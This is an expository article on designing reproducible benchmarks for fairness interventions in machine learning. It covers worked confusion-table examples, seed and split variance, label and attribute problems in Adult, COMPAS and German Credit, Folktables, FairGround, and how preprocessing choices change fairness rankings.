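# Designing reproducible benchmarks for fairness interventions in machine learning

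## What is being compared when debiasing methods are compared

A fairness intervention is a change to the data, training or outputs of a machine-learning model, meant to reduce a measured disparity between groups of people. "Debiasing method" means the same thing, but the term overstates what these methods can do. Weerts, Dudík and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fairlearn* that unfairness has social as well as technical sources, so no procedure can fully "de-bias" a system. A benchmark in this field is a common set of datasets, measures and test procedures on which researchers run several interventions under the same conditions. It should show a developer which intervention reduces the disparity most and how much accuracy is lost.

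### Classifiers, groups and errors

Most of the research concerns binary classifiers, which sort cases into two classes. For example, a bank may want to predict whether a loan applicant will repay. The recorded facts about the applicant (income, savings, years in the job) are the features, and the outcome, repaid or not, is the label. A training procedure uses past loans, whose labels the bank already knows, to fit a model that turns features into a score between 0 and 1. The bank then compares the score with a decision threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, an applicant who scores 0.62 gets the loan and one who scores 0.41 does not. The positive class is usually the favorable outcome, which *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) defines as one that gives the recipient an advantage, such as a loan or a job.

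A sensitive attribute is a recorded characteristic, such as sex, race or age, used to divide people into groups when checking for unequal treatment. A model trained without it can still treat the groups unequally, because other features can stand in for it. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023) gives the example of an insurer whose prices depend on address and smoking, both of which may correlate strongly with race.

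Comparing the decisions with the labels gives four counts, which make up the confusion table. Here are invented counts for 200 loan applicants, half older and half younger, assuming the bank knows who would have repaid.

| | Older applicants | Younger applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved (true positives) | 48 | 28 |
| Would repay, refused (false negatives) | 12 | 12 |
| Would default, approved (false positives) | 10 | 9 |
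| Would default, refused (true negatives) | 30 | 51 |

The base rate, the share of a group whose true label is positive, is 60% for older applicants and 40% for younger ones. The selection rate, the share the model approves, is 58% for the older group and 37% for the younger. Among applicants who would repay, the model approves 80% of the older group (48 of 60) and 70% of the younger (28 of 40). These are the true positive rates. Among those who would default, it approves 25% of the older group and 15% of the younger, which are the false positive rates. Accuracy is nearly the same, at 78% and 79%. Whether the model is unfair depends on which of these gaps is considered, and common fairness metrics formalize such gaps.

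Testing a model on the examples it was trained on would overstate its performance, so researchers divide a dataset into training, validation and test parts. Each such division is called a split. They fit the model on the training part, then use the validation part to compare versions of the model and choose settings such as the threshold. They use the test part only at the end, to compute the published scores. Bellamy and colleagues put 50% of each dataset into training, 20% into validation and 30% into testing, chose the threshold on the validation part, and repeated the process for 25 random splits.

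### Where an intervention can act

Pre-processing methods change the data before training. Reweighing, which Kamiran and Calders proposed, leaves every record unchanged and adjusts only how much each one counts. Suppose the bank's training data have the same make-up as the table above. If age and repayment were unrelated, each of the four combinations of group and label would contain 50 people. The real counts are 60 older repayers, 40 older defaulters, 40 younger repayers and 60 younger defaulters. An older repayer or a younger defaulter therefore gets a weight of 50/60, about 0.83, and an older defaulter or a younger repayer gets 50/40, or 1.25. In the weighted data both groups have a base rate of 50%, and any training procedure that accepts weights can use these data.

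In-processing methods change the training itself. Ordinary training searches for the model with the smallest loss, a number that grows with the errors in prediction. A fairness penalty adds a term, so that training minimizes

loss + λ × disparity,

where λ is the control parameter, the setting that fixes how strongly the method enforces fairness. Say that one candidate model has a loss of 0.40 and a disparity of 0.20, and a rival has a loss of 0.43 and a disparity of 0.05. At λ = 0 the candidate with the lower loss wins. At λ = 1 the totals are 0.60 and 0.48, and the more equal rival wins; the switch comes at λ = 0.2. The prejudice remover, a method by Kamishima and colleagues that many benchmarks include, adds such a term to logistic regression, a standard simple classifier.

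Post-processing changes a trained model's outputs without changing the model. One simple form sets a separate threshold for each group, as ThresholdOptimizer in the Fairlearn software does. If the bank lowers the threshold for younger applicants until four more repayers and six more defaulters pass, that group's true positive rate rises to 32 of 40 and its false positive rate to 15 of 60. These rates match the older group's 80% and 25%. With real data, changing one threshold seldom closes both gaps. The selection rates still differ, at 58% for older applicants and 47% for younger ones, because the base rates differ, and accuracy for the younger group falls from 79% to 77%.

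The stages at which a developer can intervene depend on their access to the model and data. Bellamy and colleagues note that someone who can only query a finished model can only use post-processing. Group thresholds require the bank to know each applicant's age when it makes a decision and to be allowed to use it, while in-processing methods, according to *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), can work without the sensitive attribute after training. Two methods with equal benchmark scores may therefore not be interchangeable in practice.

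### How shared benchmarks began

For years each new method came with its own experimental setup, because authors prepared the data to suit their own code. Some methods accept only numerical features, and some only a sensitive attribute with two values. In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) observed that much earlier work had combined this preparation with the code of the method, and that authors had often reported only one or two measures. Anyone who wanted to compare methods on equal terms first had to separate the data preparation from the method's code.

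Waller and colleagues surveyed 33 debiasing methods and concluded that their results cannot be compared directly, because the metrics, models and datasets differ. Yet 32 of the methods had been tested on the same dataset, Adult, an extract from the 1994 US census used to predict income. Han and colleagues found that the accuracies reported for Adult in different papers differ by up to 0.17. When they trained an ordinary model on Adult ten times, with new splits and seeds, the standard deviation of its accuracy was about 0.003, so this kind of chance variation cannot explain a gap of 0.17. Differences in the methods and in data handling must account for most of the gap, but readers cannot tell from the published figures how much each contributes.

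Friedler and colleagues presented an open test-bed in 2019 that separates the data, preprocessing, algorithm and measures, and runs every algorithm on the same prepared data and splits. They compared four interventions on five datasets, with ordinary classifiers as the baseline, and used ten random splits because they thought one was not enough. In 2018, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM released AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), a toolkit that provides nine interventions and about 71 metrics through one interface. They intended it partly as a common platform for benchmarking, and others have used it that way. For example, *Cascaded Debiasing* (2022), a large study of interventions in combination, relies on AIF360 for its range of methods, metrics and datasets. Fairlearn started at Microsoft in May 2018 and has had independent governance since 2021. It is mainly for practitioners, who can use it to compute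 a metric for each group and to plot several models by performance and fairness.

Shared code removes some inconsistencies, but it can also pass on a mistake to everyone who uses it. *FairPrep* (Schelter, He and colleagues, 2019) found that the test-bed by Friedler and colleagues selected the settings of interventions by their scores on the test data, which should not have informed any choice. The FairPrep framework, built on AIF360, was designed to prevent users' code from accessing the test data. Han and colleagues considered AIF360 and Fairlearn too inflexible for research, so they wrote a new benchmark for in-processing methods and ran 45,079 experiments on it.

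### Three questions behind one table of results

Suppose a benchmark reports a gap in true positive rates of 0.04 for method A and 0.07 for method B. A reader may conclude that the model produced by A is fairer than the one produced by B, or that A produces fairer models than B on average, over many training runs. A developer will probably want to know whether A will be fairer on new data.

*Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) separates questions about a finished classifier, the algorithm that produces classifiers, and several domains. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells needs the best classifier, because that classifier goes into the instrument. But if a company sells an email program that will retrain its junk filter on each customer's mail, it needs the best algorithm.

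A bank choosing between two finished models does not have to retrain either one. It needs test applicants who resemble the people the model will be used on, and enough of them in each group. The 200 applicants in the table above are too few because, with 60 repayers in one group and 40 in the other, the 10-point gap in true positive rate has a 95% margin of error of about 17 points either way. The bank should also test both models on the same applicants. For comparing accuracy, Dietterich suggests McNemar's test, which uses only the cases that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

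A researcher who proposes a method makes a claim about a procedure. One trained model is weak evidence for that claim, because training is partly random and the same method yields a different model each time. In *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, Reimers and Gurevych (2018) trained the same neural network 100,000 times for each of seven language tasks, changing only the random numbers. They assigned half of the models to "approach A" and half to an identical approach, then tested pairs of models for a significant difference in test score. At their threshold, a sound way of comparing methods should find a difference in at most 5% of the pairs, but they found one in 11% to 34%, depending on the task. When they compared the best of 50 models from each approach, chosen on validation data, the share was still 9% to 29%. The significance test was valid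 for comparing two models, but a better model does not establish that the method behind it is better.

Those scores measured accuracy, but the same argument applies to fairness metrics. On Adult, Bellamy and colleagues saw much more uncertainty in the fairness metrics than in accuracy. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained the language model BERT 25 times and used the copies to study gender bias in how it links pronouns to people. With the full set, they could measure effects that a single copy might not reveal. Suppose five runs of method A give gaps of 0.04, 0.11, 0.09, 0.12 and 0.09, five runs of method B give 0.07, 0.06, 0.08, 0.07 and 0.07, and the benchmark happened to report only the first run of each. The model from A's first run is fairer than the one from B's, but the average gap is 0.09 for A and 0.07 for B.

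Even a hundred runs on one test set don't settle how methods would perform on new data. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, stress that the error on a particular test set gives limited information about the error on new data. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports a check of this on image classifiers. The experimenters trained 60,000 networks for each of several training lengths, changed only the seed, and scored every network on two separate portions of data. After long training, a network's score on one portion barely predicted its score on the other. A claim about new people from the same population therefore needs fresh test data, or at least many different splits. A claim about another bank or another country needs several datasets, and Dietterich calls choosing an algorithm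 for new domains perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in machine learning. Few papers state these limits as exactly as *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026), a study from another field, which reports intervals over four seeds with the caveat that they describe those runs and not new photographs or new splits.

### Reproducing a number and replicating a finding

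Researchers use the word "reproducible" in conflicting ways. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 101 papers and found that the word covered eight different concerns. The Association for Computing Machinery, quoted in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023), calls a result reproducible when another team obtains it with the same experimental setup, and replicable when another team obtains it with a different setup. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) makes nearly the same distinction between "technical" and "statistical" replicability. For benchmarks, reproducing a number means getting it again from the same code and data, while replicating a finding means reaching the same conclusion with new seeds, new splits or new data.

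A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. Fixing it fixes the random choices that follow, so a second run should give the same model and the same score, although Raff and colleagues mention that rounding errors and differences between machines can cause slight variations. This is useful for finding bugs and for checking a published table, but it adds no evidence that the finding will replicate. Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019), in *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, warn that fixing the seed can limit a conclusion to that seed. They repeatedly ranked eight types of neural network by accuracy, using new seeds each time. The order changed greatly between trials on a simple dataset of handwritten digits, and was more stable on a harder set of images. A researcher with a single trial cannot know which of these situations applies. In the invented example,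 anyone who reruns method A with its original seed will get 0.04 every time and so will keep overrating A.

A finding can also replicate when its exact numbers cannot be reproduced. Friedler and colleagues had not fixed the seeds for their splits, and Schelter and colleagues could not reproduce their numbers. Schelter and colleagues still found a similar level of variability between splits when they left the models at default settings, so the finding replicated to that extent, although they attribute much of the variability to the lack of tuning. If a benchmark is published with fifty seeds, each with its own split, another team can reproduce every number and also see how much the numbers vary.

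## Which datasets can test a fairness intervention

Fifty seeds show how much a result varies on one dataset. They do not help if the dataset records the wrong outcome, or has so few people in one group that chance decides the scores. Before designers put a scenario into a benchmark (one dataset combined with one sensitive attribute and one prediction target), they should check seven things:

1. The task is meaningful. A model can predict the target clearly better than a rule that always gives the same answer, and an organization might plausibly want the prediction.
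2. The labels record the outcome they stand for, and do so equally well in every group.
3. The sensitive attribute is correct for each person.
4. The smallest combination of group and label contains enough people. The equal opportunity difference uses only people with a positive label, so a group of 1,000 with 20 positive labels has a true positive rate that rests on 20 people, and on about six of them in a 30% test set.
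5. The baseline has a disparity larger than its own variation between runs. Otherwise an intervention has nothing measurable to reduce.
6. The provenance is known: who collected the data, when, from whom, and whom they left out.
7. Researchers may lawfully obtain and use the data.

### Adult, COMPAS and German Credit

*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes three datasets as the de facto benchmark of fair classification. None of them passes all seven checks.

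Adult has 48,842 records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The documentation gives the source only as the 1994 census database. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the records to a supplement of the Current Population Survey, a US Census Bureau survey of about 60,000 households. They rebuilt the dataset with 49,531 records. Unlike Adult, their version contains each person's exact income, so they could move the threshold and see what changed.

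The $50,000 threshold was an odd choice. Median income in 1994 was $26,000, and $50,000 was the 76th percentile of all incomes, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. A model that always predicts a low income is therefore right about the large majority of Black people and women in the data. A standard logistic regression is 85% accurate overall, but 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% for women. Ding and colleagues call this pattern atypical, since models often do worse on historically disadvantaged groups.

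They also applied three interventions, one from each stage, at thresholds from $6,000 to about $70,000. Reaching demographic parity reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000, so a paper that uses only the published version of Adult is likely to understate the loss. At high thresholds, few people had a positive label, and the resulting wide confidence intervals made it hard to compare methods on equal opportunity. Even at $50,000, few women have a positive label. The cleaned version that Han and colleagues use has about 14,700 women, of whom roughly 1,600 would earn more than the threshold. A 30% test set would contain just under 500 of them, and if the model finds about half, its true positive rate for women has a 95% margin of error of more than 4 percentage points.

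COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica obtained the scores of people screened in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them with later arrests. It published the data in 2016 with an investigation that found the scores biased against African Americans. Its file on two-year reoffending has 7,214 people. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica built this file. The arrest records ended around April 1, 2016, so only people screened by April 1, 2014 could be followed for two years. ProPublica applied this cutoff to people who had not reoffended, but kept reoffenders who were screened after it. The file therefore has 998 too many reoffenders, and a two-year reoffending rate of 45.1% instead of 36.2%.

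How much this matters depends on the metric. The false positive rate of the COMPAS scores stays exactly the same, because all 998 extra people had reoffended. Barenstein found little change in the false negative rate either. But the selection rate and the share of "high risk" predictions that come true both change considerably, because they depend on the mix of reoffenders and others. A comparison on equalized odds is therefore safer than one on demographic parity, although a new model trained on this file would still learn from the inflated reoffending rate.

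Removing the 998 people does not fix the labels. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) criticizes the use of criminal-justice data as a general-purpose benchmark. The label in such data is typically a new arrest, not a new offense. Someone who offends and is never caught counts as a negative, and if police arrest one group more readily, that group will have more positive labels for the same behavior. No reliable record of actual offending exists to correct this. The sensitive attribute is also doubtful because race is recorded as an official observed it, not as the person reported it, as Bao and colleagues note in their slides. Past arrests, which serve as features, can have the same racial bias as the labels.

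*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the field's data, relays advice against demonstrating new methods on COMPAS, because results taken out of context could mislead the debate on criminal justice. Researchers find this advice hard to follow because earlier results are on COMPAS. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) acknowledges the criticism but still reports COMPAS results so that readers can compare its method with the one it improves on.

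German Credit is the smallest of the three, with 1,000 loans from 1973 to 1975. According to the *german* entry in R Documentation, 700 were good credits and 300 bad, and the sample deliberately contains far more bad credits than the bank had. The base rate of 70% is therefore a product of the sampling. A worse problem is that the column researchers use for sex combines it with marital status. Ulrike Grömping, who published a corrected edition of the data in 2019, established that sex cannot be recovered from this column. One code covers both single men and women who are not single. Yet when Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, reviewed 22 publications that used the dataset, 10 reported extracting sex or gender, so any gender gap in those 10 is between groups that the researchers partly made up.

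### Is there a disparity to reduce?

A dataset can have good records and still be useless for comparing interventions if an ordinary model already treats the groups about equally, or if the model's disparity varies widely from run to run. To check for this, Han and colleagues ran an ordinary model ten times in every scenario of their Fair Fairness Benchmark (FFB), including Adult, and reported the average disparity with its standard deviation. The table gives some of the results in percentage points. Bank contains records of a Portuguese bank's marketing calls, and the two ACS tasks come from a newer collection of census data called Folktables. Han and colleagues do not state how their equalized odds figure combines the gaps in true and false positive rate, but the published values fit the sum of the two, not the larger one.

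| Scenario | Gap in selection rate | Equalized odds figure | Recommended by FFB |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, gender | 7.36 ± 4.35 | 14.45 ± 11.55 | No |
| Bank, age | 10.88 ± 4.27 | 10.71 ± 5.68 | No |
| ACSEmployment, gender | 0.60 ± 0.20 | 10.77 ± 0.20 | No |
| COMPAS, race | 16.83 ± 3.48 | 29.03 ± 6.66 | Yes |
| Adult, gender | 16.67 ± 0.69 | 14.16 ± 3.12 | Yes |
| ACSIncome, race | 9.81 ± 0.39 | 9.72 ± 0.73 | Yes |

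German Credit's average equalized odds figure of 14.45 points is larger than ACSIncome's, but almost all of it could be noise. The smaller "gender" group has about 310 people, so a 30% test set would contain about 93 of them, 28 with bad credit, along with about 62 people with bad credit from the other group. If a model wrongly approved half of the people with bad credit in each group, its true gap in false positive rate would be zero, but with groups this small the measured gap would have a standard error of about 11 points. Benchmarks report the size of a gap without its direction, so chance gaps in opposite directions do not cancel out, and the average measured gap would be about 9 points. If the model also approved 90% of the people with good credit in each group, chance would add between 3 and 4 points for the true positive rate, for a total of about 13 points with no real disparity.

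An intervention that worked perfectly would therefore score almost the same as one that did nothing. On ACSIncome, for which FFB uses 195,665 records, removing only a quarter of the disparity would lower the figure by 2.4 points, more than three times the standard deviation. On German Credit, removing a quarter would lower it by 3.6 points, less than a third of the standard deviation.

Han and colleagues also advise against KDDCensus, a larger relative of Adult, and against three of the five Folktables tasks. They add that the recommendations are their own and that the right metric depends on the application. In ACSEmployment, for example, the selection rates of men and women differ by less than a point, so the task is no use for testing demographic parity. But its equalized odds figure is nearly 11 points and hardly varies between runs, so the task is well suited to testing error rates.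 It makes more sense to screen each scenario separately for every metric in the benchmark than to accept or reject a whole dataset.

COMPAS passes the FFB screen by a wide margin despite the problems with its labels. Repeated training shows whether a disparity is stable, but not whether the labels are correct, and biased labels can produce a large, stable disparity.

### When the labels are themselves unfair

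Random label errors make every comparison noisier, but discriminatory labels are worse because they can reverse the result. For example, a hypothetical company has 100 male and 100 female applicants, and half of each group is qualified. Past managers marked all 50 qualified men as suitable, but only 30 of the 50 qualified women. Measured against those labels, a model that copies the managers' decisions would score as more accurate than one that selects exactly the qualified applicants.

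| | Copies the managers | Selects all who are qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the recorded labels | 100% | 90% |
| Accuracy on true qualification | 90% | 100% |
| Equalized odds difference on the recorded labels | 0 | 0.29 |
| Equalized odds difference on true qualification | 0.40 | 0 |
| Demographic parity difference | 0.20 | 0 |

The correct model would appear to lose 10 points of accuracy on a benchmark that has only the managers' labels. It would also appear less fair on equalized odds, because the 20 qualified women whom the managers rejected would count as false positives. Only demographic parity would favor the correct model, because that metric does not use labels. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* notes more generally that a model's true fairness and accuracy may differ significantly from the figures computed on biased data.

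Much of the apparent conflict between fairness and accuracy could come from testing on biased labels. To find out, researchers need data with two labels for each person: a biased one for training and a better one for testing. Such data are rare because anyone who had the better label would normally have used it. Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, created a dataset about real school students whose results were already known. They asked people to predict how the students would do. These predictions, which were biased against boys and young men, serve as the biased labels, and the actual results serve as the fair ones.

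*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compared interventions on this dataset, SchoolPerformance. Every model was trained on the human predictions and tested on both those biased labels and the actual results, with five seeds. Fairer models were less accurate on the biased labels, which is the familiar trade-off, but more accurate on the actual results. The methods that looked best on the biased labels also did worse on the actual results. If this held generally, many published rankings would be misleading.

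It is too early to say that SchoolPerformance can reliably test a fairness intervention. It has only 856 students, so a 30% test set has about 257, and the check on cell sizes applies here as much as to German Credit. The people who made the predictions were not teachers or officials deciding about real students, and another group of judges might be biased differently. The students' actual results are also an imperfect standard, since a school can treat its students unequally. Defrance and colleagues accept that some bias probably remains in these results, and they call for more datasets of this kind.

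Synthetic data avoid the shortage, because a researcher who writes the program that generates them knows each person's correct label, can add as much bias as desired, and can produce as many records as needed. Such data are good for checking whether a method works as designed, but they don't show that real bias has the form the program gives it. Lenders and Calders, in *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (2023), object that simulated data are unlikely to capture the complexity and noise of real decisions. Han and colleagues make a similar criticism of *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics* (Reddy, Sharma and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark that includes artificial data in which the groups have no social meaning.

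A compromise is to add a known bias to real records. Legast, Fouss and Calders started from real datasets with little discrimination, treated them as fair, and added controlled amounts of two kinds of bias: wrong labels for one group, and the selective loss of some people from the sample. The features keep their natural complexity, and the researchers know exactly what an intervention should undo. How well interventions worked depended on the type of bias and on other characteristics of the dataset. According to Jackson, Groth and Harmouch, in *Fault Lines*, earlier research on faulty labels mostly examined random errors, which poorly imitate the errors of a manager who rejects qualified women.

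### Folktables and FairGround

To replace Adult, Ding and colleagues built the Folktables datasets from the American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million US households a year. The law requires people to answer, so the sample is far more representative than a convenience sample. The table describes the five tasks in the nationwide data for 2018. The last two columns compare a rule that always predicts the more common answer with a strong standard model, an ensemble of decision trees.

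| Task | What the model predicts | Records | Accuracy of the constant rule | Accuracy of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000, among people who work | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Public health insurance, among people under 65 with low incomes | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| ACSMobility | Same address as a year ago, among people aged 18 to 35 | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
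| ACSEmployment | Having a job, among people aged 16 to 90 | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| ACSTravelTime | Commute of more than 20 minutes, among people with jobs | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

Larger datasets solve the problem of small cells, but not the others. In ACSMobility, the model is only about two points more accurate than the constant rule. The constant rule produces no disparity because it treats everyone the same, and a model that barely improves on it can hardly produce much. This probably explains why the gap in selection rate between men and women was only 0.18 points in the FFB screen, with a standard deviation of 0.17. ACSIncome keeps the $50,000 threshold so that it can replace Adult. That threshold is less extreme in the 2018 data, where about 37% of people earned more, and the accompanying software lets researchers set other thresholds.

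Folktables also lets researchers repeat an experiment on other populations, because each task is available for every state and Puerto Rico and for each year from 2014 to 2018, which gives 255 datasets per task. All of them describe the United States, a limitation that Ding and colleagues acknowledge. None of the tasks corresponds closely to a decision about a person. One task, for example, is to predict whether someone has a long commute, but that prediction isn't used to refuse anyone anything. Researchers can use the tasks to study how interventions behave statistically, which Ding and colleagues distinguish from studying inequality itself.

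*Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) presents FairGround, the largest attempt to go beyond a handful of datasets. It contains 44 tabular datasets, from 118 records to more than 3.2 million, with software that downloads and prepares each one in a documented way. Most datasets have several sensitive attributes, and the combinations of datasets and attributes give 136 scenarios. For each dataset, the corpus lists the country, the years, the license and which value of the target is good for the person, among other things, so a designer can check provenance and access before running anything. Simson and colleagues left out datasets that were not publicly available or whose origin they could not reconstruct. They found no license for COMPAS.

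The 44 datasets come from only 22 sources, three of them synthetic. They include ten versions of Folktables, four each of Bank and German Credit, and three of COMPAS. Nearly 60% of the datasets come from the United States. Simson and colleagues say that even their geographically diverse collection, which has at most one dataset per country, is not diverse enough.

Few researchers can run every method on all 136 scenarios, so FairGround also offers smaller collections. To choose them, Simson and colleagues ran seven interventions in every scenario and recorded how each changed accuracy and fairness relative to the baseline. The selection program starts with the scenario whose pattern of changes is least correlated with the patterns in the other scenarios, then repeatedly adds the one least correlated with those already chosen. If it stops at five, the collection consists of ACSPublicCoverage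 and ACSEmployment by race, a heart disease dataset by sex, US mortgage applications by sex and race, and police stops in New York by sex, race and age. If it continues while the average correlation stays negative, it selects 22 scenarios.

Choosing scenarios with low correlations is sensible, because five datasets on which all methods behave alike are hardly better than one. But a low correlation can also mean that a scenario's scores are mostly noise, so the program may tend to select noisy scenarios. The heart disease data have only 303 patients. Han and colleagues advised against ACSPublicCoverage and ACSEmployment because their disparities were so small, although FairGround uses larger samples and groups race differently, so its disparities may differ. The collection of 22 also includes three versions of COMPAS and three of German Credit, because the program never picks two scenarios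 from one dataset but treats versions as separate datasets. Anyone who uses a FairGround collection should first train the baseline several times in each scenario, as FFB did, and drop those without a stable disparity.

### Attributes that the data leave out

Researchers can test fairness only for groups they can identify in the data. Simson, Fabris and Kern checked 36 datasets from the fairness literature for characteristics protected by human rights charters from several continents and by US and EU rules on lending and hiring. All the legal texts protect religion, but none of the datasets records it. Three datasets record disability or a health condition, but no experiment in the survey used either as a sensitive attribute. Information on wealth or social class is more common, but researchers seldom treat it as sensitive. In Adult, the most popular dataset, income is the prediction target.

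The law is part of the reason datasets lack some sensitive attributes. The EU's data protection regulation restricts the use of data on religion and health, and US disability law limits what employers may ask. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of US creditors, who have to treat applicants fairly without collecting their race, religion or sex. Some researchers infer the missing attribute from other information, such as where a person lives, but Wang and colleagues warn that a weak proxy can make the bias look larger or smaller than it is. Race is no substitute for religion either. Simson, Fabris and Kern point out that the US government classifies people from the Middle East and North Africa as white, so a comparison by race would miss much discrimination against Muslims.

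Their survey covers papers up to 2021, and coverage of disability has improved a little since then. Defrance and colleagues list it as a sensitive attribute in three Folktables tasks (ACSEmployment, ACSMobility and ACSTravelTime). But a single yes-or-no column covers very different conditions. Researchers would also have to check that each scenario has a stable disparity by disability, since FFB screened only by gender and race. Even when a dataset records small groups, researchers may merge or delete them while preparing the data.

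Image datasets nearly always contain the attribute a researcher wants, because annotators can add it afterwards. CelebA has 202,599 photographs of celebrities with labels for gender, age and other features, and UTKFace has 23,705 faces labeled with age, gender and ethnicity. These labels describe how a person looks in a photograph, which may differ from how the person identifies. They may be adequate for studying how a system treats people who look a certain way, but they are weaker evidence about legally defined groups.

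The target can have the same problem. In a common CelebA task, the model predicts whether a person is "attractive". Its selection rates for men and women differed by 52 percentage points in the FFB screen, with a standard deviation of little more than one point, so the disparity is easy to measure. But the label is an annotator's opinion, so there is no correct answer to judge a model against. Gender Shades, a well-known study of commercial face analysis, dealt with this difficulty by labeling skin type, which a photograph does show, instead of race. Wang and colleagues explain that it did so because racial categories change over time and between places, and people within one category can look very different.

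## How preprocessing changes the dataset behind the name

Two papers that report results on COMPAS may not have studied the same people. ProPublica's file on two-year reoffending has 7,214 defendants. *Fair Preprocessing* (Biswas and Rajan, 2021) used 6,889, the FairGround corpus of Simson and colleagues has 6,172, and *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) used 5,278. Adult has 48,842 records in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* but 32,561 in *Fair Preprocessing*, because the census extract comes in two files and some researchers use only the larger one.

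Preprocessing here means the ordinary preparation that all data need before training. It is separate from pre-processing interventions such as reweighing.

### From the published file to the training data

Turning a published file into a model's input data involves at least seven choices. The table gives examples from the three works above and from the survey by Simson, Fabris and Kern.

| Choice | Examples |
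|---|---|
| File version | The source of Bank offers four files, with 4,119 to 45,211 records |
| Row filters | Keep all COMPAS defendants, or drop those with more than 30 days between screening and arrest |
| Missing values | Delete incomplete records, or fill the gaps with the median or the most common value |
| Features | Use every column or only some; include or leave out the sensitive attribute |
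| Encoding | Keep age as a number, or sort it into bands |
| Target threshold | Count a medical-care score of 10 or more as high use |
| Groups | Keep six racial categories, or reduce them to two |

Some of these choices look technical but still affect fairness scores. Biswas and Rajan collected 37 working pipelines, removed one preparation step at a time and compared the predictions. They also describe a pipeline for German Credit with two steps that reduce the number of features. With both steps, the selection rate for women was 0.5 percentage points above the rate for men, and without them it was 11.7 points below. The dataset is so small and its sex column so unreliable that the exact figures mean little. But the pipeline contained no fairness intervention, and anyone who tested one on the version with both steps would have found almost no gap to reduce.

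Missing values are a harder problem, because people with incomplete records often differ from the rest. Schelter and colleagues counted 2,399 incomplete records in the larger Adult file. Of these people, 14% had high incomes, compared with 24% of those with complete records, and native country was missing four times as often for non-white people as for white people. If researchers delete incomplete records before they split the data, the test set contains none of these people. The published scores then don't measure how well a model performs for them, even though a bank would still have to decide on their applications.

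Studies disagree on whether deleting incomplete records makes models less fair. Biswas and Rajan found that deletion introduced bias in two pipelines for *Titanic* passenger data, where a fifth of the records are incomplete, while pipelines that filled in the missing values did better. By contrast, Bhatti (2025), in *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques*, artificially removed many values from three popular datasets and found that deleting incomplete records gave the highest fairness on average. Schelter and colleagues saw no significant change in the ratio of selection rates on Adult when they kept the incomplete records and filled in the missing values. No default is therefore safe, and a benchmark with many incomplete records should include at least two ways of handling them.

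### What publications leave out

Readers could allow for these choices if they knew about them. Simson, Fabris and Kern examined 280 uses of datasets in 142 publications from 2014 to June 2021, checking the papers, appendices and code for these details. Of the 280 uses, 262 involved a prediction task. Among these, 41 (16%) gave too little information to reconstruct the target, and 23 (9%) gave too little to reconstruct the sensitive attribute. For the features, the information was insufficient in 98 cases, and in another 34 a reader who knew the dataset would have had to guess. Together, these make up half of the prediction uses. Source code for the analysis was available for 108 of the 280 uses (39%).

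These figures are several years old, and documentation may have improved since then. Simson, Fabris and Kern checked papers from 2023 but did not repeat the count of missing details. They found that researchers still used mostly the same datasets and sensitive attributes.

The race column in COMPAS has six categories: African-American, Asian, Caucasian, Hispanic, Native American and Other. Of the 69 publications that used the dataset, 59 gave enough information to reconstruct how the researchers processed this column, and they did so in eight different ways. They deleted some categories in 38 publications, merged some in 20, and used the full data in one. Only two groups remained in 53 of the 59, most often African-American and Caucasian defendants. Only the publication that used the full data kept Asian or Native American defendants as separate groups.

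### Seven versions of Bank Marketing

Simson, Fabris and Kern ran an experiment on the Bank dataset to find out whether such differences change results. The task is to predict whether a customer will sign up for a term deposit after a marketing call. The nine papers they examined that used this dataset drew on two of the four available files. Their sensitive attribute was age, job or marital status, and one paper used both age and job. The papers that used age divided it into two groups in three different ways. Altogether, the nine papers used seven distinct versions of the dataset, before counting differences in the features.

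Simson, Fabris and Kern then trained the same 13 models on each version. Twelve were standard configurations from AutoGluon, a library that automates model building, and the other was a logistic regression. They averaged the scores over 10 splits and ranked the models within each version, once by equalized odds difference and once by F1 score, which combines the true positive rate with the share of positive predictions that are correct.

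Finally, they compared the rankings from each pair of versions using Spearman's rank correlation. If *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

The rank correlation equals 1 if the two rankings have the same order, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The mean correlation was 0.747 for F1 score and 0.04 for equalized odds.

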